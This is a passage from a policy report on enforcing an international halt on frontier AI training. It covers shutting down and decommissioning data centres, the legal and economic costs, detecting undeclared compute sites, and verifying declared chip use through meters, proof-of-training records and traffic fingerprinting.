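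Finally, inspectors have to confirm that the site stays off. This is the easiest check in any compute agreement, because chips cannot compute without power. They can monitor the meters, seals and doors without seeing any company's code or data. Cameras and fire protection still need a little electricity, which should come from a separate supply too small to run the racks.

The table compares three ways of taking a gigawatt site out of use. Nobody has done any of them with a rival state inspecting, so the times are rough estimates.

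| Method | Time to carry out | Time to restart | Proof that it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off and seal | Hours to a few days | Days to weeks, if staff have looked after the cooling system | Easy, but inspectors or instruments have to stay |
| Remove chips to a guarded store | About two months | Two months or more, including tests | Inspectors count the chips once, then watch the store |
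| Destroy chips | Two months or more | As long as it takes to obtain new ones | Inspectors check serial numbers and watch the destruction |

A guarded store of chips is easier to watch than a data centre. It has no large power supply, so a state that wanted to use the chips again would first have to move them to a site with one, and somebody would probably see the lorries. Inspectors could also take away a data centre's transformers. Because new transformers take so long to arrive, this might delay a restart longer than removing the chips would, and the ordinary grid could use the transformers in the meantime. But a determined government could replace them with others from the grid.

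Destroying chips has a lasting effect only if production also stops. If production continued and sales kept growing at their recent rate, companies would replace the entire stock in about eight months. The MIRI proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if states decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, a country that reversed the decision might need a decade or more to rebuild. It still favours keeping the chips so that people can go on using existing AI models.

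### What American law allows

Texas has written detailed rules for cutting off large users of electricity. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, requires utilities to ensure that large new customers' load can be curtailed when the grid operator, ERCOT, has to cut demand to prevent a collapse. Utilities must install any equipment needed for this before connecting the customer. The rule covers customers that connect to the high-voltage network after 2025, with exceptions for critical industrial and natural gas facilities. New sites above 75 MW must also disclose their backup generators. When ERCOT has used up nearly all its other options, it can order those sites with substantial backup generation to run it or reduce their load.

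The physical switch that a shutdown would need is therefore becoming standard in Texas, but ERCOT can legally use it only in a grid emergency. Even then, a data centre can comply by switching to its own generators, without turning off any chips. The state treats sites beside a power plant similarly. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, reported an order requiring one such site to cut its demand rapidly in an emergency.

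Texas officials still want data centres, but they have also used access to the grid to get information about them. In August 2026, Governor Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting for a connection and warned that projects could be refused a connection if they did not disclose their owners, finances and water use (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). A month later, the state's utility commission adopted connection rules that were softer than its own draft, dropping a non-refundable fee and giving developers more time (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

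The federal government's emergency powers are poorly suited to shutting down AI data centres. Section 706 of the Communications Act allows the President to close any "facility or station for wire communication", and to remove its equipment, after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Congress had telephone and telegraph networks in mind, and it is unclear whether an AI data centre would count. A President who acted without Congress would also have to get around the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling that President Truman could not seize the steel mills during the Korean War. A new law from Congress would provide a much safer legal basis. Companies could agree among themselves to turn machines off, but Leicht and Singer note that the administration might be able to use antitrust law against such coordination.

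### Stopping new sites is easier than closing old ones

American governments already stop new data centres on a large scale. A research group affiliated with the University of Virginia has reviewed more than 300 local moratoria in force across 45 states (Hunter, 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*). Local governments passed 196 of them between June and August 2026. The most common length is one year. Some towns have acted before any developer showed interest.

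New York was the first state to impose a statewide pause. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul stopped state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 MW or more. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that the order has no deadline and lasts until officials finish an environmental study, which Hochul expects to take about a year. It applies to new sites and expansions whose applications were incomplete on 14 July. Local permits continue, and sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research are exempt, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that a stricter bill was on its way to the governor in December. Maine's legislature had passed a statewide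 moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation.

A moratorium on new data centres limits how much computing a place will have in a few years' time, but it doesn't shut down those already running. New York's order leaves existing facilities and permits alone, according to EC&M's *New York Imposes First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. American zoning law also generally protects a lawful business that was there before the rules changed. Developers can often build somewhere else, so a moratorium would matter much more if every state had one.

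In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centre projects that add more than 100 MW of demand, and on 3 December 2026 he signed a law that streamlines federal permitting for infrastructure. Hunter notes that the law will have a limited effect on data centres because they rarely need a federal permit. For the same reason, a future President who wanted to close them would usually have no federal permit to revoke. On-site turbines may be easier to restrict because they need air pollution permits, mostly from state and local agencies. Cleanview found that permitting problems have delayed data centres with their own power plants across the country.

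### China and the European Union

In 2021 the Chinese government tried to shut down an entire computing industry when it banned Bitcoin mining, which fills warehouses with specialised chips and uses a great deal of electricity. That June, officials in Sichuan province gave power companies two days to cut off 26 suspected mines. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance recorded a fall in China's share of Bitcoin's computing power from almost half in April to nothing in July. By September the share was back at about a fifth, probably because some miners had gone on working in secret.

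China could presumably close its declared AI data centres just as quickly. Local governments own or supervise many of the companies involved, and a court is unlikely to block a decision by the central leadership. The obstacle would be political, because AI is a national priority, whereas Bitcoin mining had little support in Beijing. The return of secret mining suggests that a domestic ban can leave a substantial amount of activity in place, at least when the machines are small and easy to move.

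In the European Union, a 2017 regulation on electricity emergencies lets grid operators disconnect customers, but as in Texas, the power is meant to protect the grid. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to withdraw a general-purpose AI model from the market and fine it for refusing, but the model's data centre can stay open. National security is the responsibility of each member state, so an order to close data centres would probably have to come from national governments. Some national governments have stopped new data centres. In 2022 the Netherlands paused permits for the very largest, with a threshold of 70 MW and ten hectares.

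### What governments would owe the owners

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The amount owed for shutting down data centres would depend on the method. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so a temporary moratorium on data centres would probably not require compensation.

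The government might also owe no compensation if it ordered machines to be switched off. During the Second World War it closed American gold mines so that the miners would move to more useful work. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them nothing because it had not taken possession of the mines or used them. A data-centre owner would answer that the mines were closed for less than three years, in wartime, and that the gold was still there afterwards. AI chips, by contrast, lose much of their value over such a period.

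Owners would have a stronger claim to compensation if officials took the chips away. In a 2015 case about raisins, the US Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes goods, just as it must for land. It is less clear that the government would have to pay if it destroyed the chips. Courts have sometimes allowed states to destroy dangerous property without payment, as when Virginia cut down cedar trees to stop a disease from spreading to apple orchards. The government would have to persuade a judge that the chips were dangerous in a similar sense. Europe's Charter of Fundamental Rights and China's constitution also provide for compensation when the state takes property.

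Fair compensation for the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 would probably come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. At that price, replacing a gigawatt site with a million H100-equivalents would cost $31 billion, and replacing the world's stock would cost about $1.6 trillion. Fair compensation would be well below this because newer chips cost less for the same performance and used chips are worth less. A government could pay less by leaving the chips with their owners, switched off, but the owners would then be able to restart them.

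### What everybody else would lose

More than a billion people use AI, and most of the services they use would stop within days of a complete shutdown. Smaller models would still run on laptops and phones. Businesses that had rebuilt their customer service, programming or research around the best models would have to manage without them, in some cases after dismissing the staff who used to do the work.

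The direct loss can be estimated from revenue. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that AI data centres could earn $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. At the average 2025 demand of 18 GW, that is about $180–215 billion a year worldwide. The figure is crude because it includes sites that earn little, and AI companies have grown a great deal since then. It also leaves out the value users get from the services beyond what they pay.

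A careless shutdown would damage other services. AI-focused sites used about a third of data-centre electricity in 2025. Most of the rest ran ordinary computing such as email, payments, websites and hospital records, and cloud companies often house both kinds on one campus. Opening the breakers at the substation would cut off everything they supply. To avoid this, officials would have to shut down AI equipment building by building, or rack by rack, using the operator's plans. New York's exemptions for medical care and research suggest that many users would ask to be exempted.

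The effect on investment would probably be larger than the lost revenue. The biggest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise 75%, to about $700 billion, in 2026. Much of this spending would stop as soon as a government announced a halt, before anyone turned off a machine. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and Axios reported in November that investment in AI had helped raise the growth estimate. Some of the money and labour would go to other uses, but not immediately.

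A growing share of the spending is borrowed. According to the IEA, data-centre investment has become too large for companies to fund from their own resources. In late November 2026, Reuters reported a warning from the Bank of England that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank was worried about disappointing profits, and a shutdown would be a more extreme case. Lenders would hold debts secured on buildings that earned nothing and chips that nobody could legally use. Governments planning a halt would also need a plan for the banks, and would have to keep both secret because investors who heard of them would sell at once.

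### What the public would accept

Opinion polls show considerable support for slowing AI development. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a March 2026 Gallup survey cited by Hunter, 71% opposed an AI data centre in their area. In the November elections, voters in ten states approved 33 of 34 local measures to restrict data centres and rejected all 13 that would have helped developers. Ohio alone had 21 measures on the ballot, and 71% of people there favoured a temporary ban on new construction, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

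These results are weak evidence of support for switching off data centres that are already running. Opponents most often told Gallup they worried about water and energy use, followed by quality of life, higher bills and pollution. A developer could meet many of these objections without reducing the amount of computing, by paying for its own power plant or moving to a remote site. Someone who votes against a nearby data centre may also use a chatbot every day. The votes do show that politicians can restrict data centres and keep their jobs, which was much less obvious a year earlier. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reports that 11% of the data-centre bills it reviewed for the 2026 legislative sessions offered incentives to developers, down from 32% in Bernard's 2025 review.

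Governments could avoid much of the disruption to the public by stopping only large training runs, as Scher and colleagues propose. People would keep the AI tools they already had, and hospitals and payment systems would be unaffected. AI services might become cheaper for a time, because companies could use the chips they now use for research and training to serve customers instead.

Investors would fare less well. Companies are building data centres because they expect better models to bring in much more revenue, and a long ban on training would remove much of that expectation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Share prices would probably fall and some borrowers would probably default even if every existing service stayed online, though the losses should be smaller than after a complete shutdown because the data centres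 would still have customers. The chips would also still have power, so inspectors would have to determine what they were computing, which is far harder than confirming that a building has no power.

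## Finding data centres that have not been declared

Governments can switch off or inspect only the data centres they know about. A state that joined an agreement would declare most of its sites, and its rivals would then look for any it had left out. With today's methods they could probably find an undeclared site with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody had tried to hide it. They could not rule out smaller sites or well-hidden large ones. How much this matters depends on the size of the training runs the agreement forbids.

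### What each method can detect

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by the cooperation they need. National technical means need none from the suspected state, inspections need its permission, and automatic reports from chips need help from the manufacturers. A search for undeclared sites has to start with national technical means, because inspectors have no reason to visit a building until they have grounds to suspect it.

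Satellite images are probably the most useful of these. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre catalogue explains. From above, this equipment looks like rows of boxes with fans on top. Analysts also look for a line of backup generators and a substation, since the three together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. The size and number of the fans show how much heat they can remove, and therefore roughly how much power the computers use. Epoch AI reckons its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

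The same approach works in China. Epoch AI followed the construction of Huawei's Horinger data centre using seven high-resolution satellite images and some company and local-government statements. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. Analysts could tell that the first building was running by June 2025 because its turning cooling fans showed up as coloured streaks in the image. The site reached 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, 34 months after work began. A secret site built at that pace would be visible from space long before it was finished. But Huawei was not trying to hide Horinger, and construction began with an official ceremony.

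Some large data centres are harder to recognise. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI notes that it can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Analysts have identified some of these buildings by comparing them with Amazon sites they already knew.

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared cameras especially promising for finding concealed sites, because computing equipment gives off heat that is difficult to mask. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images show when a data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before any public announcement. However, SatVu is describing its own product, and its claim concerns sites whose location the customer already knows. Drones and aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to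 them.

Electricity records are another source of evidence. A data centre draws a large, steady load day and night, whereas demand at most commercial buildings falls when people go home. However, smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. Investigators therefore cannot tell from the load that a customer is running AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that a utility would have to provide the records, but Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring among the national technical means because spies might obtain the data instead.

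Building a data centre also leaves a paper trail. In the United States, operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often lists the number and capacity of the generators, the address and the owner. Customs records can show that chips have gone missing. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although it doesn't show which buildings they ended up in. Banks could flag large purchases of AI hardware, just as they already report suspected money laundering.

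Investigators learn more from satellite images and documents together than from either alone. Documents can be wrong or out of date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared official accounts with satellite images of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and of xAI's Colossus in Memphis. In both cases, what companies had announced was inconsistent with what was happening at the site.

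Finally, builders, engineers, suppliers and neighbours may know about a site that satellites have missed, and may reveal it. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying informants, and point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people shared $83 million after reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. An engineer in an authoritarian state would take a much greater risk, and might have no safe way to contact a foreign inspector. Wasil and colleagues therefore also suggest regular face-to-face interviews with employees, which need the state's consent.

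No method is reliable alone, but several weak ones can together give a good chance of detection. If satellites, electricity records and informants each had a 50% chance of exposing a site, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). In practice the chances are unlikely to be fully independent, because a state that carefully hides one sign of a secret project will probably take care to hide the others.

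### How detection gets harder as sites get smaller

The table summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of four sizes of site, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100. Where they don't assess small hidden sites separately, the last column follows from their conclusions about larger ones.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | If nobody hides it | If somebody hides it |
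|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but nobody could be certain there was no such site |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | Nobody could rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Much harder to detect | Detection unlikely without an informant |
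| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning, or none that stands out | Physical detection infeasible | Detection very unlikely |

The sharp drop between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents comes from the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 fits into about 2,000 square metres but has to get rid of 10 MW of heat, usually with cooling towers. In American survey data, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual.

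An operator with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices. With 100, all the equipment fits in a 12-metre container and needs only the kind of air-conditioning unit that 43% of American commercial buildings already have.

The number of innocent sites also rises quickly as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, though this is probably an undercount, particularly for China. Investigators could check each of those. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000, and a load of that size would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial electricity customers.

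Unusual locations would not change this assessment much. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge underwater sites a comparatively unlikely way to evade verification, though they do not rule it out.

### The evidence for the 10 MW limit

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for satellites relies on a single piece of open research. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program that classifies sites as data centres from satellite images. He tested it against a sample of data centres whose power capacity he had recorded. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

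The program missed four sites, which is too few to show where detection begins to fail. The largest of them used 3.2 MW, and the sample contained nothing between that and 10 MW, so the program's detection limit could be anywhere in that range. A 3.2 MW site would hold only about 3,000 H100-equivalents. The program found every site above 10 MW, but this is weak evidence of reliable detection unless the sample was large. A program that misses one site in ten would still find all 20 sites in a sample about one time in eight.

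Searching a whole country for data centres is also harder than recognising one. If a program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a hundred, a search of a million buildings would produce 10,000 false leads. Analysts would have to check these buildings by other means, and they could not rule some of them out until an inspector went inside. Koopmanschap and Barten mention sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions, but somebody has to place these near the suspected site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching.

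Intelligence agencies may do considerably better than Clymer's program, because they have sharper images, intercepted communications and human sources, and can return to the same site for years. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and describe the effect of deliberate concealment as very uncertain. Their 10,000 figure is a reasonable guide to what outsiders can do with public information when nobody is hiding anything. A major intelligence service could do better than the figure suggests, though a site that a government has worked hard to hide could be harder to find.

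### Counting the chips instead

If investigators know how many chips exist and can account for most of them, they can also work out the largest hidden cluster that the remaining chips could form.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten took from it a world total of 20.2 million, of which Epoch AI had attributed 15.7 million to named companies. (They call these chips, but the numbers match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents.) That leaves:

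20.2 − 15.7 = 4.5 million

Of these, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to "other" owners, a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace much of this 4.5 million, leaving around a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

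The limit is very rough because the 15.7 million H100-equivalents attributed to named companies are an estimate, and nobody tracked the chips from the factory by serial number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership figures describes a calculation that starts from chip companies' revenue. For example, Nvidia has disclosed that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest four or five customers, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates and company spending to divide that half among them. If the total for named companies were 5% too high, another 785,000 H100-equivalents would be missing, in addition to the million already unexplained. A treaty could make the count more accurate by requiring owners to declare individual chips and letting inspectors count them.

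Smuggling may explain a good part of the missing million. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, so many of them are probably in the "other" category, under the companies that first bought them. Its median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of that number. Because these chips are scattered among many buyers, they would be hard to find.

The total is also out of date, because the ownership figures end in 2025. The world's stock is likely to reach about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If about 5% were still unaccounted for, the upper limit would have risen to about 2.6 million.

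Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. The best public source on chip locations is Epoch AI's catalogue of sites, which has improved quickly. In November 2025 it contained 13 American data centres with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The 15% coverage figure that Koopmanschap and Barten cite comes from there. By late November 2026 the catalogue had 99 sites with 15.7 GW of power for computing equipment, and on 3 December Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%.

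At 10 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents, the catalogued sites would hold about 16 million H100-equivalents, and the uncatalogued 54% of the world's running AI chips would number about 18 million. Hardly any of these need be in secret sites, because Epoch AI's catalogue mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, misses many below 100 MW, and has only recently begun to expand outside the United States. Its coverage tripled in about a year because researchers looked harder, which suggests that a government with more money and better images could locate much of the rest.

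Epoch AI's satellite work is weaker evidence that satellites could find a site whose owner wants to hide it. Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from company announcements, news reports or other databases, and then uses satellites to study it. Its researchers sometimes find sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they found new ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft, but those companies had not tried to hide them.

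The satellite evidence at least makes the top of the range implausible. The Stargate site in Abilene has 1.02 million H100-equivalents and 824 MW to power them. A hidden cluster containing all of the missing million would be about as large, and someone would almost certainly notice it. A realistic worst case is a site of perhaps 100,000 H100-equivalents, with the remaining chips scattered in smaller groups.

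### What a hidden cluster could do

The time a hidden cluster needs for a training run follows from the formula for total FLOP. For 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP:

10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 25 million seconds ≈ 290 days

With 10,000 H100s the same run would take ten times as long, or about eight years. The table shows the same calculation for three ceilings proposed in draft agreements.

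| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |

If training runs are capped at 10²⁷ FLOP, rivals would have a fair chance of catching a violation in time. A violator who wanted to finish a run above the cap within a year would need about 79,000 H100s, nearly eight times the size at which satellites usually find a site that nobody has tried to hide. Rivals could notice the site during construction as well as during the months of training. Horinger took almost three years to reach a similar size, though some American companies have built larger sites in under two.

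A cluster of 10,000 chips might never finish such a run. Even if all its chips lasted six years, they could perform only about 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP without replacements. This limit depends on controlling the supply of new chips, since smuggled replacements could keep the cluster running.

About 80 H100s could reach a ceiling as low as 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, and satellites could not find a site that small. Such a violation would not necessarily be dangerous, because developers have already trained models with over a hundred times as much compute. States may choose a low ceiling to leave a wide margin between the first violation and the first dangerous model. They would still fail to detect some violations, and more efficient training methods would narrow the margin over time.

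### Whether hidden projects could stay small enough to escape

MIRI, which wants an international halt, argues that large projects would be hard to hide because investigators would audit suppliers, study satellite images and power use, inspect sites and protect whistleblowers all at once. MIRI expects them to find the vast majority of existing chips and, once chip factories are supervised, nearly all new ones. It also expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips wear out.

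MIRI does not claim that the search would find every chip. One of its researchers guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, but admits that nobody knows. If gathered in one place, 500,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two months, while 10,000 would probably wear out first. MIRI thinks investigators could reduce the number of undetected chips enough that it would not be a major concern, but much of the researcher's range is high enough to worry a rival.

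Part of MIRI's answer is that governments could look for people as well as chips, because a secret project would need staff who know how to train frontier models. The leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and MIRI thinks that only a few hundred are critical to progress. Governments could track where those people work much more easily than they could search every commercial building. This is a good reason to doubt that a criminal gang or a small state could build a frontier model in secret. It is less reassuring about China or the United States, where many of these people already live and the government could give them a plausible official job. MIRI accepts that the argument also becomes weaker as AI systems take over more of the research.

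Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic than MIRI about the search. They ask what existing methods can achieve, whereas MIRI expects governments that fear extinction to accept intrusive inspections and spend billions of dollars improving them. More money and access would certainly help with sites of 10,000 or more, but much less with sites of 100, because so little is visible from outside and investigators would have too many ordinary buildings to visit.

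An agreement that limited only the largest training runs could work even if some chips stayed hidden, provided that states found the big sites and controlled the supply of new chips. If an agreement forbade much smaller runs, states would have to find nearly every group of chips when it came into force, and they would depend far more on sales records and informants than on satellites.

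## Checking what declared chips are used for

Inspectors can easily confirm that a data centre is off. Checking compliance with an agreement that forbids large training runs but allows inference is much harder, because the same chips do both and the building looks the same either way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector without special tools could stand beside a computer and learn almost nothing about what it was doing. Some of these tools are already in use, but nobody has yet built the ones most likely to satisfy a suspicious rival.

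### What the host has to prove

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four claims. The host country has to show that its account of what each cluster did is true, that this work was within the rules, that the declared clusters did nothing else, and that it has no undeclared clusters. A country that wanted to cheat would pick whichever claim its rivals were worst at checking, so good evidence for three claims is of little use if the evidence for the fourth is weak. A limit on how many chips a country owns would be much easier to check, because inspectors would only need to know that there were no hidden clusters, not what the declared ones were doing.

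Governments currently take developers' word for how much compute they use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check the figures. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. The table compares the main methods inspectors could use.

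| Method | What it measures | What it can show | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Number and condition of chips | Nobody has moved or altered them | Layout of the site | Usable now |
| Power meters | Electricity use over time | Roughly how busy the chips are, and whether the pattern looks like training | Level of activity | In use, but untested against deliberate disguise |
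| Network limits | Data passing between groups of chips | The chips exchange too little data for a large training run | Very few | Perhaps a year away |
| Traffic recording | Fingerprints of all data entering and leaving | The host's records are complete | Few, if only fingerprints leave the site | A design and a software simulation |
| Re-running work | Samples of declared work | Declared inputs give declared outputs | Weights, data and code, unless the facility is sealed | Limited experiments |
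| Proof-of-training records | Saved stages of a training run | A model came from the training its owner declared | Weights, data and code | Limited experiments |
| On-chip meters | Operations each chip performs | Total FLOP | Depends on the design | No working prototype |
| Expiring licences | Whether a chip has current permission | Unlicensed chips soon stop working | Few, but the issuer may be able to disable chips | Needs research and new chips |

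### Inspectors, meters and network limits

Inspectors and cameras cannot see a computation, but every other method depends on them to stop the host from swapping chips or bypassing sensors. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing practices from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA checks a plant's design during construction to rule out hidden rooms or pipes, and it uses cameras that reveal tampering. Data centres already have security cameras, so cameras of this kind would be easy to introduce.

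Cloud companies also record power draw, network use and chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) for billing and maintenance. Software trained on such measurements recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but nobody was trying to fool it. Researchers have not systematically tested the software against disguised training runs, or published a false-alarm rate for detection from power use alone.

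Even an accurate power reading does not show how much useful computing took place. Depending on the work and the engineering, a chip may achieve anything from less than 1% to about 90% of its top speed. Baker and colleagues therefore propose "compute accounting", in which inspectors compare the chip-hours a site used with the number its declared work should have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (top FLOP per hour per chip × best achievable utilisation)

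Suppose a site runs 100,000 H100s for a year, or 876 million chip-hours, and declares 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP of permitted work. That is what the chips would do at 40% utilisation. If inspectors believe that good engineers could have reached 50%, the declared work accounts for only 700 million chip-hours:

1.26 × 10²⁷ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) = 700 million

The host may have been inefficient, or it may have used the other 176 million chip-hours for a secret run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the threshold in Biden's order. Sensors on individual chips could reduce this uncertainty, but inspectors might need millions of them. Baker and colleagues think this kind of accounting suits the early years of an agreement, when a violation still takes a lot of compute and inspectors can tolerate large errors.

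Governments could also make forbidden work impractical, which would leave inspectors with less to prove. A large training run needs fast links among all its chips and inference does not, so limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips would slow training far more than inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* discusses such limits, along with regularly wiping the chips' memory, and estimates that governments might need about a year to introduce these measures. Any one of them would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and developers would need at least another year to find a workaround, if one exists. That estimate assumes that AI is not doing the research. The paper finds no fundamental reason why the limits would hold if AI systems could invent new training methods quickly.

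### Re-running a sample of the work

If a host declares what its chips did, inspectors can repeat a small part of the work and see whether they get the same result. For inference, they would feed a random sample of users' prompts into the declared model. For training, they would pick two consecutive checkpoints, repeat the training between them with the declared data, and compare the weights.

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning" records of this kind in 2021. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit made them part of a scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs. The chips would occasionally log values from the run in a secure form, and the host would later have to supply a training record that reproduced them. Much of the later work on verification builds on this idea.

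A host could fake a convincing training record by joining pieces of different runs, or by choosing the data and its order so that an innocent-looking run arrives at weights prepared in advance. In 2023, Dami Choi and colleagues tested defences against this. The host must use random starting weights and a random data order, neither of which it can choose, and inspectors check that each checkpoint has memorised the most recent data most strongly. Baker and colleagues think these defences are powerful but note that few experiments have been done. They also point out that some training, including much reinforcement learning, generates its data as it runs, so nobody can fix the order beforehand. The code could also be deceptive, for example by appearing to train a model while only copying in finished weights hidden in the data.

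Honest hosts can also fail the test. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and GPUs do not always add them in the same order, so the same job can give slightly different answers. Baker and colleagues list six causes of such differences during inference and a remedy for each. The simplest remedy for the rounding problem is to use whole numbers. In April 2026 DeepSeek published software that makes a leading model's calculations exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

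Re-running the work requires the weights, data and code, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and give the other a result it can trust, without revealing the data. Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips already have a feature for this, called confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute has tried the approach in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers such technology adequate for less sensitive work on a limited scale.

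For more sensitive work, the two sides could share a guarded data centre. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors supply and operate the chips, while the host controls everything that leaves the building, including people and radio signals. The only output might be "pass" or "fail". *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing a similar facility with narrow-purpose verification devices in ordinary data centres. The devices would collect the evidence, and the facility, which both sides would have checked, would analyse it in private.

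### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

Re-running declared work doesn't detect a forbidden training run that the host leaves out of its records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes to reveal such omissions by recording all data entering or leaving a data centre.

All cables to the outside world would pass through a gateway that computes a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal its contents. The rival would receive only the hashes, and the host would keep the data. Later, inspectors would choose some of the hashes at random, and the host would have to produce the matching data and show, in a guarded facility, which declared work it came from. If the host had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding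 at least one false record.

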